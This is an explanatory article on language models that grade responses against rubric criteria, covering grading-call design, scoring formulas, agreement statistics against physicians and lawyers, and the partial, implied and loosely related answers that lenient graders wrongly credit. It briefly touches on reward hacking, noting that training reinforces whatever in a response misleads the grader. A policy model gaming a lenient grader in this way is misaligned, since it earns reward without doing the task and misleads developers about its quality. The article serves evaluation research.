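# How language models that grade by rubric criteria go wrong: leniency, self-preference, unsupported claims and injected instructions

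## How a model grades a response one criterion at a time

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight in points for each criterion. Examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them for questions that have no single correct answer. A simple program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't decide whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate and suitably cautious. A doctor can judge such a reply, but can't review the many thousands that a benchmark or a training run produces. So developers use a language model, the grader, which reads a response and decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. Papers also call the grader a judge or a verifier.

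*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which produce a score for each dimension of quality. Atomic rubrics divide the judgement further, reducing every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Grading one criterion at a time usually means grading with an atomic rubric.

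### The grading call

A grading call is one request to the grader, containing the conversation, which ends with the response being judged, then the text of a criterion, then instructions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, print a sample from the medical benchmark HealthBench in which a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone asks how to fix their posture. One criterion, worth 9 points, requires direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture. Another, worth minus 5, is a negative criterion, which means it describes a fault and a response that meets it loses points. The fault in this case is not advising professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse.

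Negative criteria are easy to grade backwards. A good answer to the neck question includes the warning, so the correct verdict on the minus-5 criterion is "not met". A grader that answers "met" because the response did well wrongly deducts five points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use a prompt with several paragraphs on this mistake. In their example, a user asks whether smoking is good for them and the response says no. The criterion reads "fails to give the user accurate information", and the grader should return "not met" because the information was accurate.

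The same prompt tells the grader to return "met" for a criterion with several parts only if every part holds, unless the criterion introduces those parts with a phrase such as "for example". So a response that warns that iron supplements can cause cramps meets a criterion about unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", even though it mentions none of those three.

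The grader returns a verdict, met or not met, often with a short explanation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, requires a sentence or two of evidence with every verdict. It also allows a third answer, "cannot assess", and the paper's benchmark runs leave such criteria out of the score by default. Wang and colleagues use Qwen3-32B as the grader during training, and it returns only true or false for each criterion.

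In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how the order of explanation and verdict affects a grader's accuracy. They used two small graders, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, and took the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, though it also made the graders more likely to accept a criterion as met. The researchers suggest that a weak grader that explains first may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. Anyone auditing a grader should keep in mind that an explanation written after the verdict cannot have shaped it.

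### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once

A model can grade a response against ten criteria in ten separate calls or in one. The argument for separate calls comes from research on human raters. As early as 1920, psychologists described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the marks for separate qualities. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite this work and reports of related effects in language models as their reason for making separate calls the main condition. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises far less.

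Grading each criterion in a separate call seems to improve accuracy more for some graders than for others. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, putting the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct returned "met" more often at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle positions, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used whole-rubric calls throughout, with graders that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In a check on medical responses, grading each criterion alone changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways in September 2026, and their main conclusions held in both cases.

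*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that grading each criterion in a separate call tends to raise agreement with people, based on earlier work on essay scoring and instruction following. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding representative examples and context to a rubric raised agreement, and that more complex criteria tended to lower it.

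### Overall ratings and comparisons

A grader can also give a single overall rating instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10, and a cruder one in which it rates the response on the same scale without a rubric. In both versions, the model weighs one quality against another internally, where nobody can inspect it. A doctor reviewing a rating of 6 cannot tell which requirement the response missed, or confirm or correct the grading point by point. Even so, the single rating guided by a rubric gave the strongest overall results when used for training, ahead of the weighted sum of separate verdicts.

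The other common method is comparison, in which the grader reads two responses to the same prompt and judges which is better. Mahmoud and colleagues do this without a rubric. Their graders score both responses from 1 to 7 on qualities such as completeness and conciseness, and see every pair in both orders because graders can favour a response for its position. A grader comparing responses can take into account padding or a subtle falsehood that a rubric's author never thought to list, which criterion grading cannot do even if every verdict is accurate. But a preference for one response doesn't show whether either is good enough.

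### From verdicts to a score

Two formulas are common for turning verdicts into a number. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use, one adds up the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, negative ones included, and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

score = (sum of weights of met criteria) ÷ (sum of positive weights)

In the second, which Mahmoud and colleagues use, a response earns points for each fault it avoids, and the divisor is the sum of all weights with their signs removed:

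score = (positive weights met + sizes of negative weights not met) ÷ (sum of the sizes of all weights)

Take a rubric with four criteria and a response that meets the first, third and fourth.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | met |
| Second | +3 | not met |
| Third | +2 | met |
| Fourth (a fault) | −4 | met |

The first formula gives (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.30. The second gives (5 + 2 + 0) ÷ 14 = 0.50, because the response earns 0 for the fault it didn't avoid.

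Adding the total penalty weight, here 4, to the top and bottom of the first fraction gives the second, so 3 ÷ 10 becomes 7 ÷ 14. Both formulas therefore always rank responses to one prompt in the same order, but the scores differ. A blank response that meets no criteria scores 0 under the first formula and 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, under the second. A response that commits the fault and does nothing else scores −0.40 under the first and 0 under the second. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* uses the first formula but raises any negative result to 0, so the blank response and the faulty one both score 0. Scores from papers with different scoring conventions therefore can't be compared directly.

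Gunjal and colleagues keep negative weights out of their weighted sum by phrasing each fault as something the response avoids and giving that criterion a positive weight. In the example, the fourth criterion would become a +4 criterion that the response fails, and the score would again be 7 ÷ 14.

Suppose the grader wrongly marks the second criterion as met. This is a false positive, a verdict of "met" where the correct label is "not met". This one wrong verdict out of four doubles the score under the first formula, from 0.30 to 0.60, and raises the score under the second from 0.50 to 0.71.

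If the grader overlooks the fault and returns "not met" for the fourth criterion, the scores rise even more, to 0.70 and 0.79. This error is a false negative, but it raises the scores just as the false positive did. To separate errors that raise a score from errors that lower it, Zhang and colleagues reverse the verdicts on negative criteria before counting errors, so that "positive" always means the outcome that helps the score.

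### Where the scores go

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in May 2025, is a prominent benchmark of this type. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians, and about 48,000 criteria in all. The rubrics cover factual accuracy, safety and communication. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader from the GPT-4 family decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is based on the weighted verdicts. Arora and colleagues also compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts.

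The same scores can serve as rewards for training a model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those whose rewards are high relative to the rest of the group.

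In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early example, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged seven or eight criteria per prompt. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Grading each criterion separately takes around 120 verdicts per prompt, which helps explain why developers often choose a cheap grader for training even when a better one exists.

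GRPO compares rewards within a group, so a grading error matters when it affects some responses more than others. If the grader wrongly credits all 16 responses with the same criterion, every reward rises by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. If two responses both deserve 0.30 and the grader wrongly credits one of them with the +3 criterion, that response receives 0.60, and training reinforces whatever in it misled the grader.

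The policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. Zhang and colleagues counted these groups in a science training run with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the grader. Such groups made up 2.6% of the total when the grader judged one criterion per call and 33.8% when it judged the whole rubric in one call.

### Measuring a grader against reference labels

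Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they take as correct. The labels may come from human experts, a program or a panel of stronger models. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match, but it can mislead badly when responses meet most of their criteria.

In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, the reference labels mark 80 criteria as met and 20 as missed. A lenient grader returns "met" for 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. A stricter one returns "met" for 66 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. A third, useless grader always returns "met".

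| Measure | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

The lenient grader has the highest raw agreement, and the useless one scores only six points lower. The other measures reveal the problem in different ways.

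The true positive rate is the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met, which is 78 ÷ 80 for the lenient grader. The false positive rate is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as met, which is 12 ÷ 20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. The lenient grader's accuracy is 0.975 on met criteria and 0.40 on unmet criteria, so its balanced accuracy is 0.69. A grader that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

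Macro-F1 is calculated from the precision and recall of each kind of verdict. For "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly unmet criteria that it finds. The lenient grader's precision is 8 out of 10 and its recall is 8 out of 20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number, and here it is 0.53. The same calculation for "met" gives 0.92. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.73, so the rarer verdict counts for as much as the common one.

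Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The lenient grader returns "met" 90% of the time, and the labels are "met" 80% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. They actually agree 86% of the time, which is 12 points above chance out of a possible 26, so kappa is 12 ÷ 26 = 0.46.

The gap between agreement and kappa also appears in real data. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports in early 2026. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of criteria, but kappa was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement.

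The mix of met and unmet criteria also limits comparisons between studies. If the lenient grader kept the same true and false positive rates on a set in which responses met only half the criteria, its raw agreement would drop from 86% to 69%. Its balanced accuracy would not change, but its kappa would fall from 0.46 to 0.38, so even kappa depends on the set as well as the grader.

Papers also define false positive and false negative figures differently. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, grading medical responses, had 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so the error figures are shares of all verdicts. Counted that way, the lenient grader in the table would have a false positive figure of 12%, although it wrongly accepts 60% of the criteria that responses fail.

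Macro-F1 also depends on the number of possible verdicts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of human annotators. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when a third was added for partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit introduces ambiguity. It may, but much of the drop could come from the measure itself, because random guessing among equally common labels scores 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

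## How well model graders agree with human experts

Two experts who grade the same response against the same criterion often reach different verdicts. A model grader that returns a single verdict can't match both, so its agreement with experts can't reach 100%. Researchers therefore usually compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, which is useful but easy to misread.

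### HealthBench's physicians

For HealthBench, Arora and colleagues collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 responses, using 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations. In May 2025 the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 and got 0.707.

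Both figures compare the grader with each physician's verdict separately. If two physicians agree on 76% of items, the best possible grader would match both of them on those items and one of them on the rest, so it would match 88% of their verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored below any maximum calculated this way, but some of its apparent errors are disagreements between physicians.

The comparison also leaves out most of HealthBench's criteria. Physicians wrote most of them for a single conversation each, and none of those are among the 34 consensus criteria. For the questions that *Does the Citation Matter?* put to Google, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation.

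*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) adapts part of HealthBench for Japan. It also includes a small check of graders in English, on 412 items with 852 verdicts from the original physician data. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, compared with 0.728 for the physicians against each other.

### Agreement on other benchmarks

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks with rubrics from 182 professionals. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three model graders judged responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse. The two better graders scored slightly higher than the experts on Cohen's kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so the study doesn't settle whether those graders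 or the experts are more reliable. The researchers chose o4-mini as their grader because it was cheaper.

Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement among experts on whether the criteria were valid. For this figure, a second expert read each rubric and accepted or rejected its criteria, without judging whether any response met them. Lawyers and financiers seem to agree more readily on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it.

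The Japanese project tested the largest set of late-2026 graders. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge one response, written by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6, in each of 77 consultations. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements, which left 997 reference labels. The researchers tested five models as graders, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of nine configurations. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851.

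Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report higher figures in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their Chinese-language rubrics link each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or textbook. Three physicians each gave 1,296 verdicts on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 questions about laboratory reports. An automated grader called the CEC Agent scored 0.930 against the physicians' majority verdicts.

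The table gives macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa for each study. Where a model had several reasoning settings, the row uses the best one.

| Study | Grader | Reference labels | Grader: macro-F1 | Grader: kappa | Experts: macro-F1 | Experts: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | each of two professionals | 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini | each of two professionals | 0.801 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.589 |
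| Akyürek and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | each of two professionals | 0.765 | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | two physicians, disagreements settled | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.512 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | two physicians, disagreements settled | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.512 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | two physicians, disagreements settled | 0.847 | 0.695 | 0.756 | 0.512 |
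| Hisada and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | two physicians, disagreements settled | 0.824 | 0.651 | 0.756 | 0.512 |
| Hisada and colleagues | GPT-6.1-Sol | two physicians, disagreements settled | 0.795 | 0.593 | 0.756 | 0.512 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CEC Agent | majority of three physicians | 0.930 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.810 |

The ResearchRubrics graders, at 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts, fall between those of HealthBench and PRBench.

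### Reading the experts' own agreement

In the Japanese study, every grader scored higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, 0.756. A grader can do this and still be less accurate than the physicians, because the two figures measure different things. The grader's score compares it with settled labels, while the 0.756 compares one physician's opinion with another's, so errors by either physician can lower it. For example, two physicians who are each right 86% of the time and make mistakes independently are both right or both wrong, and so agree, 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 76% of the time. A grader that is right 85% of the time would score higher than that despite being less accurate than either physician.

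Hisada and colleagues also compared each physician's verdicts with the settled labels. The two sets scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than all nine grader configurations. This comparison favors the physicians because the labels mostly come from their own verdicts, so the study can't show whether the graders or the physicians are more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues used a fairer design. They tested each physician against the other two, and a fourth settled any disagreement between those two. On average the physicians scored 0.904, a little below the grader's 0.930. But every response came from one model, and the researchers didn't validate the grader on the other open-ended part of their benchmark.

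Scores also varied with the kind of criterion. On clinical calculations, the grader scored 0.968 and the physicians 0.962. On whether a response had correctly applied evidence to the patient, the scores fell to 0.848 and 0.801. The grader scored lower than the physicians only on spotting critical errors, at 0.906 against 0.930, though its margin of error there was wide.

Experts agree more when they have a reference answer to compare with. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared 1,994 short answers with known answers and marked each one wrong, partly right or right. The annotators' kappa averaged 0.801, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.792 with them. Graders agreed much less on German law exams. In a 2024 study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average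 of 6.47 points. Matching the experts is therefore a much weaker achievement when grading law exams than when grading short factual answers.

### RubricEval: a test built from disputed verdicts

On the benchmarks above, easy criteria can raise a grader's average. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues) concentrates on difficult ones. Its test set, released in March 2026, contains 3,486 verdicts on whether a response followed its instructions. Typical criteria require that a list run from oldest to newest or that the response stay in an assigned role. People wrote or checked all the criteria, and nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters generated the responses.

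Language models made the reference labels in three rounds. Four graders (DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) first judged each response against its whole rubric in one call, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, with reasons. The criteria on which they now agreed, after disagreeing in the first round, became the easy subset, which has 2,034 verdicts. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four sets of reasons and each gave a verdict. The criteria on which these two agreed became the hard subset, which has 1,452 verdicts, and the researchers dropped the others.

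GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.41% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard subset, where guessing gives 50%. On the hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-5.1 72.28%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.04% and o3 84.81%.

The selection itself lowers some of these numbers. When four graders split on an item, at least one of them is wrong, so if they repeated their verdicts, the four could not average more than 75% on the hard subset, however good they were on ordinary criteria. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both subject to this limit. GPT-4o had no part in the selection, but it may well struggle with the same items as GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer. Its 55.97% measures its performance on criteria that divide strong graders, not how often it errs on a typical rubric.

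The score for o3 has the opposite problem, since o3 helped set the labels and part of its 84.81% is agreement with its own earlier verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 also helped set the labels, but a version of it scored only 73.55%. Gemini 3 Pro had no role in the labelling and nearly matched o3 on balanced accuracy, with a slightly higher macro-F1.

To check the labels, two people graded a random sample of 160 items from both subsets and discussed their disagreements. They agreed with the model-made labels on 85.0% of the items, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. If roughly 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader would score about 85%, which o3 and Gemini 3 Pro already do. Readers can't tell from this test whether either model is better than the labels, or which of the two is better.

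Label errors explain much less of GPT-4o's result. If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, and balanced accuracy is treated as ordinary accuracy, a grader with true accuracy *a* scores 0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*), because it gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong. GPT-4o's score of 0.56 then implies a true accuracy of about 0.59, still close to guessing. The same formula gives o3 a true accuracy of almost 100%, which is hard to believe and suggests that o3 shares some of the labels' mistakes.

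Studies that treat the verdicts of a panel of stronger models as correct, as Zhang and colleagues did, have the same problem. They count a grader's mistake as correct when the panel makes the same mistake.

### One criterion at a time, with reasons first

Pan and colleagues also tested how accuracy depends on the way a grader is called. On a sample from both subsets, two graders judged either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once, and either gave reasons before their verdicts or gave only verdicts. The figures are balanced accuracy.

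| Grading call | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 60.95% | 63.40% |
| Whole rubric, reasons first | 69.90% | 70.44% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 68.95% | 75.47% |
| One criterion, reasons first | 77.38% | 82.17% |

Both changes helped both graders, but the researchers built the test set in a way that favours this result. They included an item only if whole-rubric grading had produced a disagreement, so that method was bound to look poor. The labels on the easy subset came from four models that graded one criterion at a time and gave reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of those models, and it scored 95.72% on the easy items when it graded this way again. The gains for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are better evidence because it had no part in the labelling, though the selection of items also affects those gains.

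A second experiment avoids the selection problem. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 graded the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CFBench, a Chinese benchmark of instructions with several constraints. When the graders received the whole rubric in one call and gave no reasons, GPT-5.1 scored the responses at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. When they graded one criterion per call and gave reasons first, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. The more careful method roughly halved the gap, but a developer could still move a model's score by 12 points by choosing a different grader. The experiment measured consistency between graders and included no human verdicts, so it can't show which grader was right.

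Other studies found smaller or opposite effects. Mahmoud and colleagues found that separate calls barely changed agreement with experts, and the small graders that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly did better when they gave the verdict first. In late 2026 Hisada and colleagues found that extra reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's macro-F1 from 0.851 to 0.820 at the low setting and 0.825 at the medium one, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their prompt always asked for an explanation before the verdict, so these results show the effect of adding reasoning to a short explanation. Current graders may need only a short explanation, but there is too little evidence for a general rule.

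### Answers that people wrote and answers that models wrote

In practice, most model graders judge text written by models, and *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, suggests that this makes a difference. The study used 45 solutions to 15 exam cases, a third written by people working alone, a third by people with AI help and a third by language models. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing where it came from. The main model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the same solutions on ten dimensions, such as legal grounding and structure. Because it gave a score for each dimension, the results bear only indirectly on met-or-not-met verdicts.

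The overall agreement looks good. The grader's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and kappa was 0.60 for whether a solution passed. Its marks differed from that average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest of the three human marks were 23.9 points apart on average.

Nagl and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which compares the grader with each reviewer in turn. The grader wins against a reviewer if its marks are at least as close to the other reviewers' marks as that reviewer's own are, after a small allowance in the grader's favour. It has to win against at least half of the reviewers to stand in for a human one. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers. The other four graders, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not pass.

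On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the five. Results dropped for all six graders, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's marks and the human marks fell to 0.64, with a marked drop on whether the legal result was correct. The study doesn't establish why, but one possibility is that a model can produce the expected structure and vocabulary of a legal opinion without applying the law to the facts, and that the grader is less likely than a lawyer to notice.

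The sample included only 15 model-written solutions, and even on the human-written ones the confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of wins runs from 15% to 95%. The test's designers recommend 50 to 100 items per reviewer, but each reviewer here had marked between 7 and 21. The contrast is a reason to validate graders on model-written answers, but the sample is too small to measure how much worse graders do on those answers.

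### Ambiguous and faulty criteria

Sometimes a grader and an expert disagree because the criterion has no clear answer. Physicians working on the Japanese version of HealthBench found many such criteria in the original. One reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another awards 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct. Eight of the 79 cases include a criterion requiring the response to have no factual errors, which one reviewer considered impossible to judge.

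In another case, about a mother taking an antidepressant, one criterion gives 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose, and another takes away 10 points for recommending such a change without first consulting her psychiatrist. A grader could apply both criteria correctly and still produce a meaningless score. The reviewers flagged 67 items in all, and Hisada and colleagues traced about a third of them to faults in the original criteria. Measures of agreement don't detect this kind of fault, because a grader and a physician can agree on whether a response meets a bad criterion.

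Graders also depend heavily on how much of the answer the rubric supplies. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions in August 2026. Consistency between graders, on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer. Without either, consistency fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Many rubrics for open-ended questions have no official answer. The study had no human raters, so it shows when graders agree with one another but not whether they are right.

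### What an average leaves out

Raw agreement is still the most common way to report a grader's quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared it with kappa for 21 graders, including models as recent as April 2026. On MT-Bench, where a grader chooses the better of two responses, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every grader. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that people rated equal.

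The ranking of graders changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the objectively correct response. A grader's agreement with physicians is therefore weak evidence of how well it will agree with lawyers.

Macro-F1 has a different weakness. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses HealthBench's method, recommends it because it penalises both false positives and false negatives. For the same reason, the score doesn't show which kind of error a grader made. Suppose a response meets 50 of 100 criteria, all with equal positive weights. One grader's only mistakes are accepting 15 unmet criteria, and another's are rejecting 15 met ones. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.85, but the first gives the response 65% and the second gives it 35%.

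A high correlation can hide the same error. Han and colleagues describe a grader whose scores correlate with the human scores at 0.95 but are always 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its kappa is only 0.45.

Two late-2026 graders, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had almost the same macro-F1 on the Japanese consultations, 0.851 and 0.847. Both were stricter than the physicians' settled labels, but by different amounts. On a scale where full marks are 1, Qwen3.8-27B lowered the average score for a consultation by 0.046, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its default setting, lowered it by 0.130. Individual scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 0.144 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.197 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

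## Why graders credit criteria that a response does not meet

The late-2026 graders in the Japanese study were stricter than the physicians' settled labels. Many of the cheaper graders that developers use in training tend to be too lenient, returning "met" for criteria that a response fails. In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of error for seven candidate graders. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference label.

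| Grader | Medical: false positives | Medical: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
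| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All seven graders made more false positives than false negatives in both subjects. Because the figures are shares of all verdicts, subtracting the false negatives from the false positives gives the number of percentage points by which a grader raises the share of criteria counted as met. On medical prompts, the increase is 1.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 3.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 36.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-4o-mini was much more lenient on science, where it added 15.4 points.

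A grader's error rates on met and unmet criteria depend on how many criteria the responses met. On a similar set of medical prompts, the three reference models gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 29% of the available points, so a reasonable guess is that 30% of the criteria were met and 70% were unmet. On that assumption, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 7% of the unmet criteria and rejected 11% of the met ones, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 15% and rejected 23%. Both graders made more false positives than false negatives only because the responses left so many criteria unmet. Qwen3-30B-A3B is lenient on either measure, since it accepted roughly half of the unmet criteria and rejected about 3% of the met ones.

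The reference labels come from a panel of three models, so some of these errors may be the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 0.802 against the experts, and the panel members scored between 0.797 and 0.809, so there is no strong reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763, which supports the view that it is a weaker grader.

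### Partial, implied and loosely related answers

To study how graders wrongly credit criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from four training runs. In each case, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B had credited a criterion that all three panel members had rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence for each case naming the requirement the grader had failed to enforce. Grouping these sentences gave three main categories, and GPT-5.4-nano assigned each case to one of them.

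Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and one criterion reads "advises resting the ankle and explains when to start moving it again". The response recommends two days of rest and doesn't mention movement. A grader that returns "met" has accepted part of a compound criterion as the whole. This category of error accounted for 36.0% of the cases. In nearly all of them, the response satisfied one condition and missed another. In a few, it listed too few items, such as two warning signs when the criterion asked for three.

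The grading prompt already told the graders to accept a criterion only if every part of it held. In more than a third of the errors, therefore, the graders broke an explicit rule, and stating the rule more firmly seems unlikely to solve the problem. Splitting the ankle criterion into two would remove the need for the rule, but would require another verdict. It would also change the score, because the response would earn credit for the advice to rest.

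Another criterion reads "states that being unable to put weight on the foot may mean a fracture". The response says to get an X-ray if walking is impossible. A reader can infer that the X-ray is to look for a fracture, but the response never says so. In 34.6% of the cases, the grader treated unstated content as stated. In about half of those, it inferred the main claim, as here. In the rest, the response made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required.

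In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a loosely related point as the required one. In most of these cases, the response was on the right topic but lacked the specific instruction. For example, a response might say that cold can help with swelling when the criterion is "recommends applying ice for up to 20 minutes at a time". In others, the response offered something other than what the criterion required, such as a rigid splint instead of an elastic bandage.

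The categories overlap. If a criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, and a grader credits a response that gives only the recommendation, the error could count as crediting a partial answer or as crediting unstated content. The percentages therefore suggest that all three errors are common, but the small differences between them are not good evidence that one is more common than another.

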